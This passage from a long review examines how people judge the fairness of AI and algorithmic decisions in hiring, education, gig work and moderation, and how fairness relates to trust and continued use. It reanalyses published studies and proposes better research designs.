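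The evidence that the decider does not matter is also weaker than the Bayes factors suggest. The published averages for procedural fairness work out at 3.04 for the AI and 3.22 for lecturers on a five-point scale. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.13 points in the AI's favour to 0.49 in the lecturers' favour, and allowing for similarities between students in the same course would widen it. In Moritz's meta-analysis, the average gap for procedural justice was 0.28 standard deviations, which would be about 0.4 points here, so the students' reactions could have been typical.

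The effect of the fairness statement is harder to interpret because students were told that the process was fair but did not go through a fairer one. The lecturers' assurance gave them no information they could check and no way to object. Many probably already assumed that the process was fair, since lecturers rarely announce that a process is unfair. Substantive information has been more effective. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment with official letters, reasons specific to the case raised ratings by about a point, and in the 2023 loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, a right to contest the decision raised procedural fairness. But participants in both experiments were observers, so the results do not show how much a reason or an appeal would console a student who got her last choice of topic.

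All three experiments on outcomes compared a large difference in results with a small difference in procedure. People either got what they wanted or did not, while the procedures differed by a few sentences of description. The experiments show that outcomes affect fairness ratings, but they cannot show that outcomes generally matter more than procedures. If one group of students had learned that the lecturer gave the best topics to friends, even those who got their first choice might have called the process unfair.

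### When losing makes the decider matter

A bad outcome can also make people look more closely at who made the decision. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants, most of whom imagined a workplace decision about themselves by a human resources manager or an AI system. In the first two experiments, the decision settled a dispute with a colleague. In one, 177 students in Asia might win or lose credit for a project and a job offer, and in the other, 421 Americans might win or lose a bonus. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair, unbiased and impartial the decider was.

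| Comparison | Students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of losing when a manager decided | −1.84 | −2.35 |
| Effect of losing when AI decided | −0.89 | −1.51 |
| AI compared with manager, among winners | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| AI compared with manager, among losers | +0.72 | +0.53 |

Losing lowered fairness ratings for both the AI and the manager, but the manager's fell more. Losers rated the AI as significantly fairer than the manager, while the small differences among winners could easily be due to chance. The Americans who thought the decision-maker was fairer also found the decision more acceptable. In another scenario, about a driver who had caused an accident while speeding, they were also more committed to the company.

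This differs from the field experiment, in which the decider made no detectable difference even to students who disliked their topics. The disputes may explain why, since a manager choosing between two colleagues may have a favourite, while a lecturer sharing out presentation topics gives students less reason to suspect one. Two of the three questions were also about bias and impartiality, and people readily see software as impartial. Choi and Chao suggest another reason, that their participants risked losing what they already had, whereas job applicants in earlier research hoped to gain something new.

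One of the experiments measured behaviour. An AI or a research assistant supposedly judged how well 218 students did in a practice round of a dot-clicking task. All were told that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to practise five more times. Students thought the AI was fairer than the assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round, after adjustment for their first scores. Choi and Chao conclude that perceived fairness made the students engage more with the task. But the students rated fairness after the final round, so doing well could have raised their ratings.

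In the last experiment, 1,092 people lost a dispute over a bonus. Some of them first read that AI can learn to copy managers' biases. Choi and Chao report that this warning removed the AI's advantage over the manager, but their coding compares each group with the average of all three. The AI scored 0.14 points above that average without the warning and 0.01 above it with the warning, so the manager must have scored about 0.15 below it. The AI's lead therefore fell from about 0.29 points to 0.16. Each difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, so the warning may have removed the advantage, halved it or had no effect.

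### How much outcomes can explain

Outcomes clearly influence ratings of both fairness and trust, but it does not follow that they explain why the two ratings go together. If the outcome were the only connection between them, then

correlation of fairness with trust = correlation of outcome with fairness × correlation of outcome with trust.

In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the outcome explained about 12% of the variance in fairness ratings, a correlation of √0.12 ≈ 0.35. If the outcome influenced trust as strongly, it would produce a correlation between fairness and trust of only 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12. Researchers usually find much higher correlations. In Schoeffer and colleagues' pilot, every participant read about people whom the system had refused a loan, so the outcome never varied, yet the correlation was 0.78. Most of Nguyen and Connolly's respondents had no outcome to react to.

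Favourable outcomes are therefore a poor explanation for the link between fairness and trust in surveys about imaginary systems. A more likely explanation is that people had already decided how much they trusted software. Outcomes could explain more of the link among people with a lot at stake. If job seekers' results correlated at 0.7 with both their fairness and trust ratings, the results alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between the ratings.

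### Following the same students over a semester

Earlier trust can influence how fair a procedure seems because most procedures are ambiguous. When an AI teaching assistant gives a surprisingly low mark, a student who trusts it may assume that the marking scheme was strict, while a student who does not may suspect bias. This reverses the order in fairness heuristic theory, which proposes that people use fairness judgements to decide whether to trust.

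Fu and colleagues tried to find out which comes first from their three surveys of 450 Chinese undergraduates. They used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. "Panel" means that the same people answer repeatedly, and "cross-lagged" means that researchers use each opinion to predict the other at the next survey. The random intercept is each person's usual level, which the model separates from temporary changes:

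answer = average for that survey + student's usual level + deviation from it

For example, suppose that one student's trust is usually 4.2 out of 5 and another's is usually 3.0. If the second student gives 3.6 in one survey, his deviation is +0.6, even though he still trusts the assistant less than she does. In a simplified form, the model then relates these deviations over time:

later fairness deviation = s × fairness deviation + a × trust deviation + error

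later trust deviation = t × trust deviation + b × fairness deviation + error

Here s and t show how long a deviation lasts. If a is positive, students who trust the assistant more than they usually do tend to rate it as fairer than usual four weeks later. If b is positive, a rise in perceived fairness comes before a rise in trust.

Some students are always trusting and always inclined to call things fair. In a model that doesn't separate out each student's usual levels, this can look like an effect of one opinion on the other. Stable differences between students accounted for 38% to 47% of the variance in the answers. When the researchers ignored these differences, the paths from trust to later perceived fairness rose from 0.09–0.14 to 0.13–0.19.

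The table shows the paths between procedural fairness and the three grounds for trust, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Kind of trust | Trust to later procedural fairness | Procedural fairness to later trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22) | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 0.08 |
| Benevolence | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) | 0.06 |
| Integrity | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 0.04 |

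All the paths from trust to fairness are statistically significant and none of the reverse paths are. Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence is asymmetric, with changes in trust preceding changes in fairness more reliably than the reverse. But a significant result and a non-significant one can be close together, so the difference itself needs testing. Both ability paths have a standard error of 0.04. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

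√(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057

and the difference of 0.08 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.19 (p ≈ .16). This pair of paths therefore doesn't establish that trust affects fairness more than fairness affects trust. The estimates may not be independent, but they would need to correlate at nearly 0.5 for the difference to become significant. The researchers applied the same kind of test to their results on motivation and softened their conclusions as a result, but they did not apply it to trust and fairness.

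The full set of results is more suggestive. The researchers estimated nine pairs of paths, covering distributive and interactional fairness as well, and in every pair the path from trust to fairness was larger than the reverse path, with averages of 0.11 and 0.05. But the pairs come from the same students and overlap heavily, so they are not nine separate confirmations. Removing all the paths from trust to fairness made the model fit significantly worse, while removing all the reverse paths did not, but this again only compares significance levels. A more direct test would force the two paths in each pair to be equal and check whether the fit got worse. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could run this test.

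The effects are also small. Based on the published figures, a student whose trust in the assistant's ability is half a point above her usual level would be expected to rate its procedures about 0.05 points fairer on a five-point scale four weeks later.

Removing stable differences also does not remove the effects of events during the semester. Many of the students used systems that graded their work or gave feedback on it. A run of good marks could raise a student's trust immediately and her fairness ratings more gradually. The model would then show trust predicting fairness, even though the marks had caused both. The researchers did not measure how favourable the assistant's decisions were, so favourable outcomes remain a possible explanation here too. They acknowledge a similar problem with software updates and changes in course difficulty.

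The timing of the first survey may also have hidden an effect of fairness on trust. The students had been on courses that used AI assistants for at least a month before it, and according to fairness heuristic theory, people form their judgement early and tend to keep it. If fairness had shaped the students' trust in the first week, most of that effect would already have been part of their usual levels of trust when the study began.

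### An inconsistency in the trust scores

Another reason for caution is that two of the study's analyses gave very different results for how closely the three kinds of trust are related. In the first survey, trust in the assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity correlated at only 0.19 to 0.20, so they looked like almost separate opinions. But the students' usual levels of the three correlated at 0.68 to 0.78, which suggests they are nearly the same opinion.

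Fu and colleagues explain that usual levels combine three surveys and so contain less noise. That would produce some difference, but a rough calculation suggests that it cannot easily explain one this large. The correlation in a single survey should be a mixture of the correlation between usual levels and the correlation between temporary deviations:

0.20 ≈ 0.43 × 0.73 + 0.57 × correlation between deviations

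In the equation, 0.43 is the approximate share of variance due to usual levels, and 0.73 is the midpoint of the range of their correlations. Solving it gives about −0.2. Allowing for the greater variation in answers to the first survey brings the figure closer to zero. Either way, a student who suddenly found the assistant more competent would be no more likely to think that it cared about her interests or acted on good principles, which is possible but would be surprising. In the same data, trust and fairness correlated at 0.52 to 0.60, much more strongly than the three kinds of trust did with one another.

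The researchers recommend that developers focus on technical competence early, because trust in ability had the strongest path to procedural fairness. But if the three kinds of trust are really one general opinion, ranking them makes little sense, and the difference between the paths for ability (0.14) and integrity (0.11) is well within the margin of error anyway. The unusual correlations do not prove that the paths are wrong, but someone should reanalyse the data before anyone relies on those paths.

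### Beliefs about who decides

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also treats beliefs about the decider as a source of perceived fairness. The researchers interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists, then showed 223 others a description of how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. The city used either an AI alone or an AI that screened reports for a civil servant, who made the decision. The descriptions also varied in whether the AI followed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

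Participants thought the AI and civil servant together were more able and more benevolent than the AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also thought the pair had more integrity. People who rated the decider's ability and integrity more highly thought the process was fairer. In a mediation analysis, these two beliefs accounted for the civil servant's effect on perceived fairness.

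The researchers described the case in the third person so that participants would not react to a result of their own. This makes favourable outcomes an unlikely explanation and leaves earlier beliefs as a plausible one. But random assignment shows only that adding a civil servant changed people's opinions, not which opinion changed first. Participants always rated the decider before fairness, and a model in which a fairer process made the decider seem more able might fit the data just as well. The link between fairness and integrity is also partly a matter of definition, since integrity includes a sense of justice. The link with ability is more informative because a competent official can still be unfair.

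In another exploratory analysis, people who agreed with the city's rental rules considered the process fairer, possibly because they thought the decider had more integrity. A landlord who objects to the rules might therefore call any way of enforcing them unfair.

According to Yurrita and colleagues, Colquitt and Rodell found in 2011 that employees' fairness judgements and their views of a human manager's benevolence affected each other. Ability did not predict fairness in that study. Colquitt and Rodell argued that able managers may reward some staff more than others, so not everybody benefits from their skill. People may need to believe that software is competent before they call it fair, whereas they tend to take a manager's competence for granted.

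### A design that would separate the explanations

To separate the three explanations, researchers need to change the procedure, the outcome and people's earlier trust independently of one another. Randomly rejecting job applicants would be unethical, but course topics offer a realistic alternative:

1. Before students use the allocation tool, the researchers ask how much they trust it. They then show half of them an accurate record of how often the tool gave earlier students a topic they wanted.
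2. They randomly give half the students a better procedure, in which students can explain their preferences and ask a lecturer to reconsider an allocation.
3. All students rate the fairness of the procedure before they know their topics.
4. When several students want the same topic, a lottery decides who gets it.
5. Students rate fairness and trust after the result and again some weeks later.

In their pure forms, the explanations predict different results.

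| What the researchers change | If fairness produces trust | If outcomes produce both | If earlier trust produces fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure | Fairness rises, then trust | Little change | Little change |
| The outcome | Little change | Fairness and trust both change | Little change |
| Knowledge of the tool's record | Trust may rise, but fairness does not | Little change | Trust rises, then fairness |

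The two online experiments with random outcomes already show that the second row will not be "little change", so the remaining question is how much the other two rows add. Measuring all three effects in one study, on the same people and scales, would let researchers compare their sizes directly. They would need about 800 students to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in each row with 80% power, and more students if they had to assign whole courses instead of individuals.

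Even with this design, a student who can ask for a second look has less to lose from a bad allocation, so she may trust the tool more even if she doesn't think it is fairer. Researchers could address this by testing several procedures that protect students equally well but differ in how fair they seem. If trust rose most under the procedures that students had rated as fairest before they knew their topics, it would be much harder to explain the difference in trust without fairness.

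## From trust to continued use

People deciding whether to keep using a system can draw on their own experience of it, unlike people deciding whether to adopt one. Surveys about adoption, such as the one of 2,612 Dutch citizens, therefore provide little evidence about why people keep using a system.

The information systems researcher Anol Bhattacherjee proposed what became the standard explanation in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001). The expectation-confirmation model adapts a theory from marketing about why customers buy a product again. A person expects something of a system, uses it, and compares her experience with what she expected. Confirmation is how well the experience lives up to the expectation. The model has three equations:

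usefulness = a × confirmation + error

satisfaction = b × confirmation + c × usefulness + error

continuance intention = d × satisfaction + e × usefulness + error

For example, a shortlist in which two-thirds of the candidates are good will please a recruiter who expected half to be good and disappoint one who expected nine in ten. When Bhattacherjee tested the model on online banking customers, satisfaction predicted their intention to keep using the service more strongly than usefulness did.

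The original model includes neither fairness nor trust. In a study of web-based learning, Chiu, Chiu and Chang (2007) added distributive, procedural and interactional fairness as possible influences on satisfaction. Venkatesh, Thong and colleagues (2011), in *Extending the two-stage information systems continuance model*, added trust in a study of online government services. People may also have expectations about fairness. If two employers' appeals are equally slow, applicants may resent the delay more when the employer had promised a prompt human review. A promise of fairness could therefore attract people at first but drive them away later if it isn't kept.

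### Drivers who work under an algorithm

Platform drivers have first-hand experience of working under an algorithm and can often quit. For *Algorithmic control and gig workers*, Wiener, Cram and Benlian (2021) surveyed 621 people in the United States who drove for Uber at least once a week in spring 2019. They distinguished two ways the app controls drivers. Gatekeeping restricts who may drive, for instance through background checks and automatic deactivation. Guiding influences how drivers work, through ratings, feedback and advice.

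Drivers also rated how far the app's control respected their autonomy, treated them fairly and protected their privacy. The researchers combined these ratings into a legitimacy score and estimated the following paths, all statistically significant.

| Path | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeping → legitimacy | −0.39 |
| Guiding → legitimacy | +0.48 |
| Legitimacy → intention to keep driving for Uber | +0.58 |
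| Legitimacy → use of workarounds | −0.55 |

The legitimacy score mostly reflects fairness, which correlated 0.90 with it, compared with 0.70 for privacy and 0.19 for autonomy. Drivers who thought the app treated them fairly therefore tended to want to stay. But the researchers adapted their fairness questions from a study of online shopping, and the published paths do not separate procedural from distributive fairness. They also did not measure trust, so the survey cannot show whether trust explains the link between fairness and wanting to stay.

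Everyone surveyed was still driving, but almost half of new Uber drivers stop within a year, according to a 2015 study that Wiener and colleagues cite. If the drivers who found the app most unfair had already left, the survey missed the people who could reveal most about quitting, and the link between fairness and staying is probably stronger than it appears.

When Wiener and colleagues reversed their model, so that intentions and workarounds influenced legitimacy, its errors rose by 30%. They see this as support for their original causal order, but acknowledge that a single survey can only show associations. They adjusted for drivers' ride-hailing income and job satisfaction, but a general liking for Uber could still explain part of the link.

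Workarounds are a more concrete outcome than intentions. Some drivers switch the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests, and some cancel rides to avoid bad ratings. Among drivers who considered the app equally legitimate, those who reported more guidance used more workarounds. Perhaps detailed feedback taught them how the system worked and therefore how to get round it.

A smaller survey suggests that fairness and privacy may affect different behaviours. In *The Influence of Algorithmic Control on Gig Drivers' Coping Behavior*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that among 197 ride-hailing drivers, judgements about fairness predicted compliance with the algorithm, while judgements about privacy predicted fewer workarounds. A combined legitimacy score would hide this difference.

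Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at procedural fairness in *Fair Dealings with Algorithms?*, a survey of 435 Uber drivers. Drivers who thought the app matched and evaluated them fairly were more satisfied with their jobs and felt more supported by the company. A companion paper, *Fairness in Algorithmic Management* (2024), found that the fairness of outcomes was particularly important for this feeling of support. These results connect fairness with satisfaction, which comes just before continuance intention in Bhattacherjee's model, but job satisfaction is broader than satisfaction with an app.

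Unfairness could also make drivers leave without affecting their trust. A driver who never expected the company to act well has little trust to lose, but if she believes the app gives the best trips to others, she may find every shift stressful and quit because of the stress. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure drivers' stress and trust, then follow them until some left.

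### Students who already use generative AI

Two studies published in July 2026 asked students whether they intended to keep using generative AI. Both measured trust but not fairness. The semester-long study by Fu and colleagues measured trust and fairness, but related them to motivation to learn, not to continued use.

Wan and Lu (2026), in *When ease of use is not enough*, surveyed 703 university students in north-western China who had used AI tools. The table shows how strongly each opinion predicted the students' intention to keep using the tools, with the other opinions held constant.

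| Opinion | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Confidence in their own ability to use AI (self-efficacy) | 0.44 |
| Usefulness | 0.25 |
| Signs that the university supports AI use | 0.17 |
| Encouragement from other people | 0.14 |
| Trust in the AI's accuracy, stability and privacy | 0.08 |
| Ease of use | −0.09 |

Interviews with 25 students suggest why trust mattered so little. Twenty-four of them doubted the accuracy of AI tools but used them anyway, and all 25 described checking or correcting the output. One complained that the tools invented journal citations, which had to be looked up in databases. Students who can check an answer have less need to trust its source. Trust may matter more to a rejected job applicant, who cannot check a screening program this way.

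Self-efficacy's lead is less certain than it appears in the table, because the questions about self-efficacy and continuance intention may partly measure the same enthusiasm. The two scales scored 0.89 on the check of whether they are distinct, just below the limit of 0.90 that Wan and Lu used. A student who is confident about using AI without a teacher's help is very likely to say that she plans to use it regularly.

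Trust seemed much more important in *Unpacking the dual-path trust mechanism driving students' continuance intention toward campus GenAI* (Li and Yu, 2026), a survey of 633 students about AI services on campus. Li and Yu distinguished "system-like" trust in a service's competence, stability and privacy from "human-like" trust in its benevolence and integrity. The coefficients for students' intention to keep using the services were 0.27 for system-like trust and 0.44 for human-like trust, but the difference was not significant.

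Part of the contrast with Wan and Lu comes from the design of the models. Wan and Lu compared trust with five other influences on intention, while Li and Yu's model allowed only the two kinds of trust to affect intention directly. A rough calculation from Li and Yu's published correlations gives coefficients of about 0.31 and 0.43 when the two kinds of trust are the only predictors. Adding usefulness reduces them to about 0.25 and 0.38, which are still considerable.

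The rest of the difference may come from what the students were judging. Li and Yu asked about services such as academic counselling and career planning, and career advice is harder to check than a citation. Their measure of human-like trust also includes integrity, so fairness may already be part of the trust score.

If people rely on trust mainly until they have experience, its influence should fade with use. In Wan and Lu's survey, the coefficient for trust was 0.13 among students who had used AI for up to three months and 0.05 among those who had used it longer. This difference was not significant (p = .21), and the survey compared different students instead of following the same ones as they gained experience.

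### Applicants and students who leave or protest

People can seldom opt out of being assessed by an algorithm, but they may be able to avoid the organisation that uses it. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving an unsatisfactory organisation, from voice, which means protesting in the hope of changing it. Voice in this sense is different from being able to speak during a procedure.

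Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, studied 304 students at a German university. The students read about admissions decided by a committee or with the help of AI, and rated the fairness of each. They then imagined that the algorithm had rejected them and said whether they would avoid the university or protest. The table gives standardised coefficients for the algorithm's perceived fairness, with asterisks marking significant results.

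| Kind of fairness | Avoiding the university | Protesting | University's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | −0.14* | −0.14* | 0.06 |
| Distributive | −0.05 | −0.30* | 0.37* |

The students rated fairness before they imagined being rejected, so the imagined rejection cannot explain their ratings. But the ratings did little to predict who would avoid the university. The whole model explained only 4.4% of the variance in avoidance, and ratings of the algorithm's fairness accounted for less than half of that. The model explained 16% of the variance in protest.

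Marcinkowski and colleagues conclude that procedural fairness affects exit and distributive fairness does not. The evidence for this contrast is weak. On the original five-point scales, the coefficient was −0.129 for procedural fairness and −0.054 for distributive fairness, with standard errors of 0.056 and 0.065. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference of 0.075 has a standard error of about 0.086, so it could easily be due to chance. The study also measured procedural fairness with only one statement, "The procedure is unbiased", which leaves out accuracy, appeals and respect.

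Another result suggests that earlier attitudes mattered. Students who thought human committees were unbiased were also less inclined to avoid a university that used an algorithm. If they had simply preferred the fairer procedure, confidence in committees should have made them more inclined to avoid the algorithm. A general trust in universities would explain both views.

Studies of job applicants mostly concern whether people would apply. *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring* (Babaee and Shank, 2025) found that trust and perceived procedural fairness both helped explain the effect of AI hiring on people's intention to apply. *Algorithms in personnel selection, applicants' attributions about organizations' intents and organizational attractiveness* (Koch-Bayram and Kaibel, 2023) found that algorithms made an employer much less attractive, partly because people were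 less likely to think that the employer wanted to select well or cared about applicants' well-being. Such doubts about motives are close to a lack of trust in the employer, and better software might not remove them.

Applicants can also sue, and Acikgoz, Davison and colleagues (2020) asked about this response in *Justice perceptions of artificial intelligence in selection*. A lawsuit may matter more to an employer than withdrawal, because it can affect whether the tool stays in use for everyone.

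### Recorded behaviour

Intentions are the weakest of three kinds of evidence about continued use, because people often fail to carry them out. Reports of past behaviour, such as drivers' accounts of their workarounds, are better, but people can forget what they did or hide it. Records are best, provided they capture behaviour relevant to the question.

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, recorded how fast people worked in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. The 15-day experiment involved 50 workers who collected goods from shelves, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. The researchers randomly chose half to receive their lists of goods from a person, while the others scanned a barcode and got their lists from a machine. An algorithm set the lists for both groups, so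 the work was equally difficult.

Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the assignment process about one standard deviation fairer. They also worked 17.9% faster, or 15.6% after adjusting for workers' characteristics, the time of day and the workload. The gains lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with different workers had similar results. The company paid by the hour, so workers had no obvious financial reason to speed up.

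According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the faster work to perceived procedural fairness. In support of this explanation, the largest gains came from workers who cared most about fairness. But the researchers randomly assigned only the source of the lists, not how fair workers judged it to be, so other factors could have contributed. Workers may also have disliked taking orders from a person, or chatted with whoever handed out the lists. The nearly 4,500 lists came from only about 25 workers in each group, so a few unusually fast people could have affected the result.

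Knowing that an algorithm is involved can also reduce productivity. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a field experiment from 2021, tested the use of AI to give employees feedback on their work. It reports strong evidence that AI improved the quality of feedback and made employees more productive, but that telling them the feedback came from AI made them less productive. The tasks may explain the contrast with the warehouse. Handing out lists is close to what Lee called a mechanical task, whereas evaluating someone's work seems to require human skills. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that in earlier research, productivity tended to rise when workers valued AI's impartiality and expected a human manager to be biased.

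*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* states its main finding in its title. That finding is a reason for caution about treating effort as a sign of satisfaction, because people may keep working hard while their conditions get worse. Productivity also differs from continued use, since a productive worker can still resign a month later.

Records from online moderation cover a longer period. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). Users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots. The researchers did not measure fairness, and users may simply have learned the rules. Moderators may also have given explanations mainly to users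 who seemed willing to improve.

*Social media governance* (Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues, 2021) found that Facebook users who thought the company had enforced its rules fairly against them were less likely to break the rules again. This comes closer to the claim about fairness, but people who already respected the rules may have been more inclined both to accept the enforcement and to behave well. Fewer violations also do not prove that users stayed, because someone who leaves Facebook can no longer break its rules.

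| Strength of the outcome measure | Study | Outcome | Connection with fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest: intention | Wiener and colleagues | Driving for Uber | Part of a legitimacy score that predicted it |
| Weakest: intention | Wan and Lu; Li and Yu | Using generative AI | Not measured |
| Weakest: intention | Marcinkowski and colleagues | Avoiding a university | Weak link with procedural fairness |
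| Stronger: reported behaviour | Li, Tang and colleagues | Complying with the algorithm | Fairness predicted it |
| Strongest: recorded behaviour | Bai and colleagues | Speed of work | The machine raised both |
| Strongest: recorded behaviour | Tyler and colleagues | Breaking rules again | Fairness predicted less of it |

The studies that recorded behaviour therefore measured cooperation with a system more than continued use of it. An employer or platform could provide better evidence by combining early fairness and trust ratings with a year of login or resignation records.

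### How small the effect on behaviour could be

Even if every link in the chain is real, the effect of fairness on behaviour could be small. Suppose that the standardised links are 0.5 from fairness to trust, 0.4 from trust to intention and 0.5 from intention to behaviour. These numbers are invented. If fairness affects behaviour only through this chain, the link between the two ends is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

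Fairness would then explain 0.10², or 1%, of the variance in behaviour. If half of all users thought the system fair and half of all users stayed, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who thought it fair stayed, compared with 45% of the others.

A practical improvement would have a smaller effect, because it would not turn everyone who thinks the system unfair into someone who thinks it fair. Suppose that a new appeal process raises perceived fairness by half a standard deviation, and that 80% of users normally stay for a year. The standard deviation of staying, counted as 1 or 0, is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The expected increase is therefore

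0.5 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.02

The share who stay would rise from 80% to 82%. This increase would matter to a platform with a million users, but an experiment would need about 12,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study with a few hundred participants could easily find a clear effect on fairness ratings and none on behaviour.

The result depends heavily on the middle link. If the coefficient for trust is 0.08, as in Wan and Lu, instead of 0.4, the product falls to 0.02. The total effect could also be larger than 0.10 if fairness affects behaviour in other ways, such as by reducing stress. If general attitudes or good outcomes produce some of the correlations, multiplying them will overstate the effect of a fairer procedure.

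### Usefulness, habit and the lack of alternatives

Usefulness can keep a system in use even when people think it is unfair, particularly if it benefits some people and is unfair to others. For example, a recruiter saves hours with a ranking tool, while the applicants have no say in whether she renews the subscription. The applicants' views on fairness affect continued use only if they reach the employer, through complaints, lawsuits or a shortage of good applicants.

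Limayem, Hirt and Cheung (2007), in *How habit limits the predictive power of intention*, found that the stronger people's habit of using a technology, the less well their intentions predicted whether they kept using it. A recruiter who has opened the same ranking every morning for three years may now do so without deciding to. If so, her opinion of its fairness may affect her use again only when something interrupts the routine, such as a major update or a lawsuit. This would also fit fairness heuristic theory.

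People may also stay because they have no better alternative. Suppose a driver earns $22 an hour on a platform, and its unfairness bothers her as much as losing $3 an hour would. The work is then worth $19 an hour to her. She stays if her only alternative is worth $15, and leaves if a rival offers work worth $20. Without the unfairness, she would stay in both cases. Fairness therefore changes her decision only when her best alternative is worth between $19 and $22, although the unfairness bothers her either way.

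Many drivers have limited alternatives. In a 2015 survey commissioned by Uber and cited by Wiener and colleagues, 42% of women and 29% of men said they needed a flexible schedule for family, education, health or other reasons. A job with fixed hours may not suit them, however unfair the app seems. But 37% of the drivers in Wiener and colleagues' own sample also drove for Uber's rival Lyft. They can move a few hours a week to the other app without closing an account, so hours worked would be a more sensitive measure of continued use than whether they quit.

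Wiener and colleagues adjusted their results for whether drivers worked for both companies and how much they depended on the income. This removes differences in drivers' average intention to stay, but it does not show whether fairness matters more to those who can leave. Testing that would require comparing how strongly fairness is linked to intention to stay among drivers who can leave and those who can't. A stronger test would measure drivers' opinions of their current app before a rival enters their city. If fairness affects whether people stay, the drivers who rated their current app least fair should be the first to move their hours to the new one, even when both apps pay the same.

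## When a system seems fairer than it is

If perceived fairness produces trust, it can do so whether or not the system is fair. An employer can win applicants' trust by improving the procedure or by improving only their opinion of it, and the second is often cheaper. Fairness and trust ratings rise in both cases, so ratings alone cannot show whether the procedure improved.

The table shows what each combination of fact and opinion costs the people a system judges.

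| | Seems fair | Seems unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair system** | Applicants trust it with good reason and bear only the mistakes that any method makes | Qualified people stay away or waste time on hopeless appeals, and the employer may return to a worse method |
| **Unfair system** | Applicants accept rejections they should challenge, so the harm continues | The harm is the same at first, but applicants appeal, complain, leave or sue, which may force a change |

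An unfair system that seems fair is especially dangerous because it discourages people from defending themselves. In an invented example, software wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants, and half of those who appeal get an interview. If 20% appeal, 100 people get interviews. If a warmer rejection letter makes the process seem fairer and only 5% appeal, 25 people do. The letter could improve the employer's fairness ratings and console applicants through the fair process effect, but 75 fewer of them would get interviews.

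Suspicion therefore has some value, even when it is mistaken. Mobley would have had little reason to sue Workday if he had thought its software was fair, and his lawsuit gives a court a reason to examine how the software works.

### Whether opinions follow formal fairness

Judging whether a system seems fairer than it is requires a standard that doesn't depend on opinion. Computer scientists usually use formal fairness, which means satisfying a stated numerical rule. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are two such rules. A stricter one, equalised odds, requires a system to select the same share of suitable applicants from each group and the same share of unsuitable ones.

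Such rules are hard to apply when the groups differ. A cancer test that always gives a negative result is 98% accurate in a group where 2% of people have cancer, but 90% accurate in a group where 10% do. The test treats everyone identically, and its accuracy differs because the cancer rates do. Researchers use the term infra-marginality for this problem, in which differences in underlying rates produce differences in fairness measures even without discrimination. But an underlying rate can itself reflect injustice. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, discuss records of American defendants in which 21% of Black people and 12% of White people were rearrested, and note that unequal policing may explain part of the difference.

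Tong and colleagues surveyed 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning, between November 2023 and January 2024. Participants read about a cancer-detection system for two racial groups and learned how accurate a model was when developers trained it on each group alone, for example 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. They then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both groups:

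- one that was 88% accurate for both;
- one that was 83% accurate for both;
- one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly above the 83% compromise. Its lead over the system that was 88% accurate for both races was less certain, but any lead is surprising, because the 88% system would be more accurate for Race B and no less accurate for Race A. Participants may have treated the original figures as a natural starting point, or doubted that anyone could build the better system.

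Participants also considered what might have caused the gap in accuracy. If the group with better results had supplied more training data, they had no clear favourite among the three systems. If it had supplied less, so that a shortage of data could not explain the other group's worse results, they were more inclined to keep the gap. A simple parity rule leaves out this sensible reasoning, so an opinion that conflicts with the rule isn't necessarily wrong. But participants never learned why the accuracies differed. Also, of the 380 people who began the survey, only 85 completed it and passed the quality checks, so they may be unusually attentive as well as unusually technical.

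*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* provides a clearer test, because some of its algorithms were described as openly discriminatory. In two experiments, 1,193 people in the United States read about an algorithm that recommended applicants for interviews or defendants for release on bail. Some read that it treated everyone equally, some that it favoured historically marginalised groups, and some that it favoured historically privileged ones, while others read nothing about how it treated groups.

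Participants thought equal treatment was fairest and condemned the algorithm that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the one that favoured the marginalised. In hiring, liberals trusted and supported it more than conservatives did. In bail decisions, White participants thought it less fair than other participants did. An average rating for such a system would not reflect either group's opinion.

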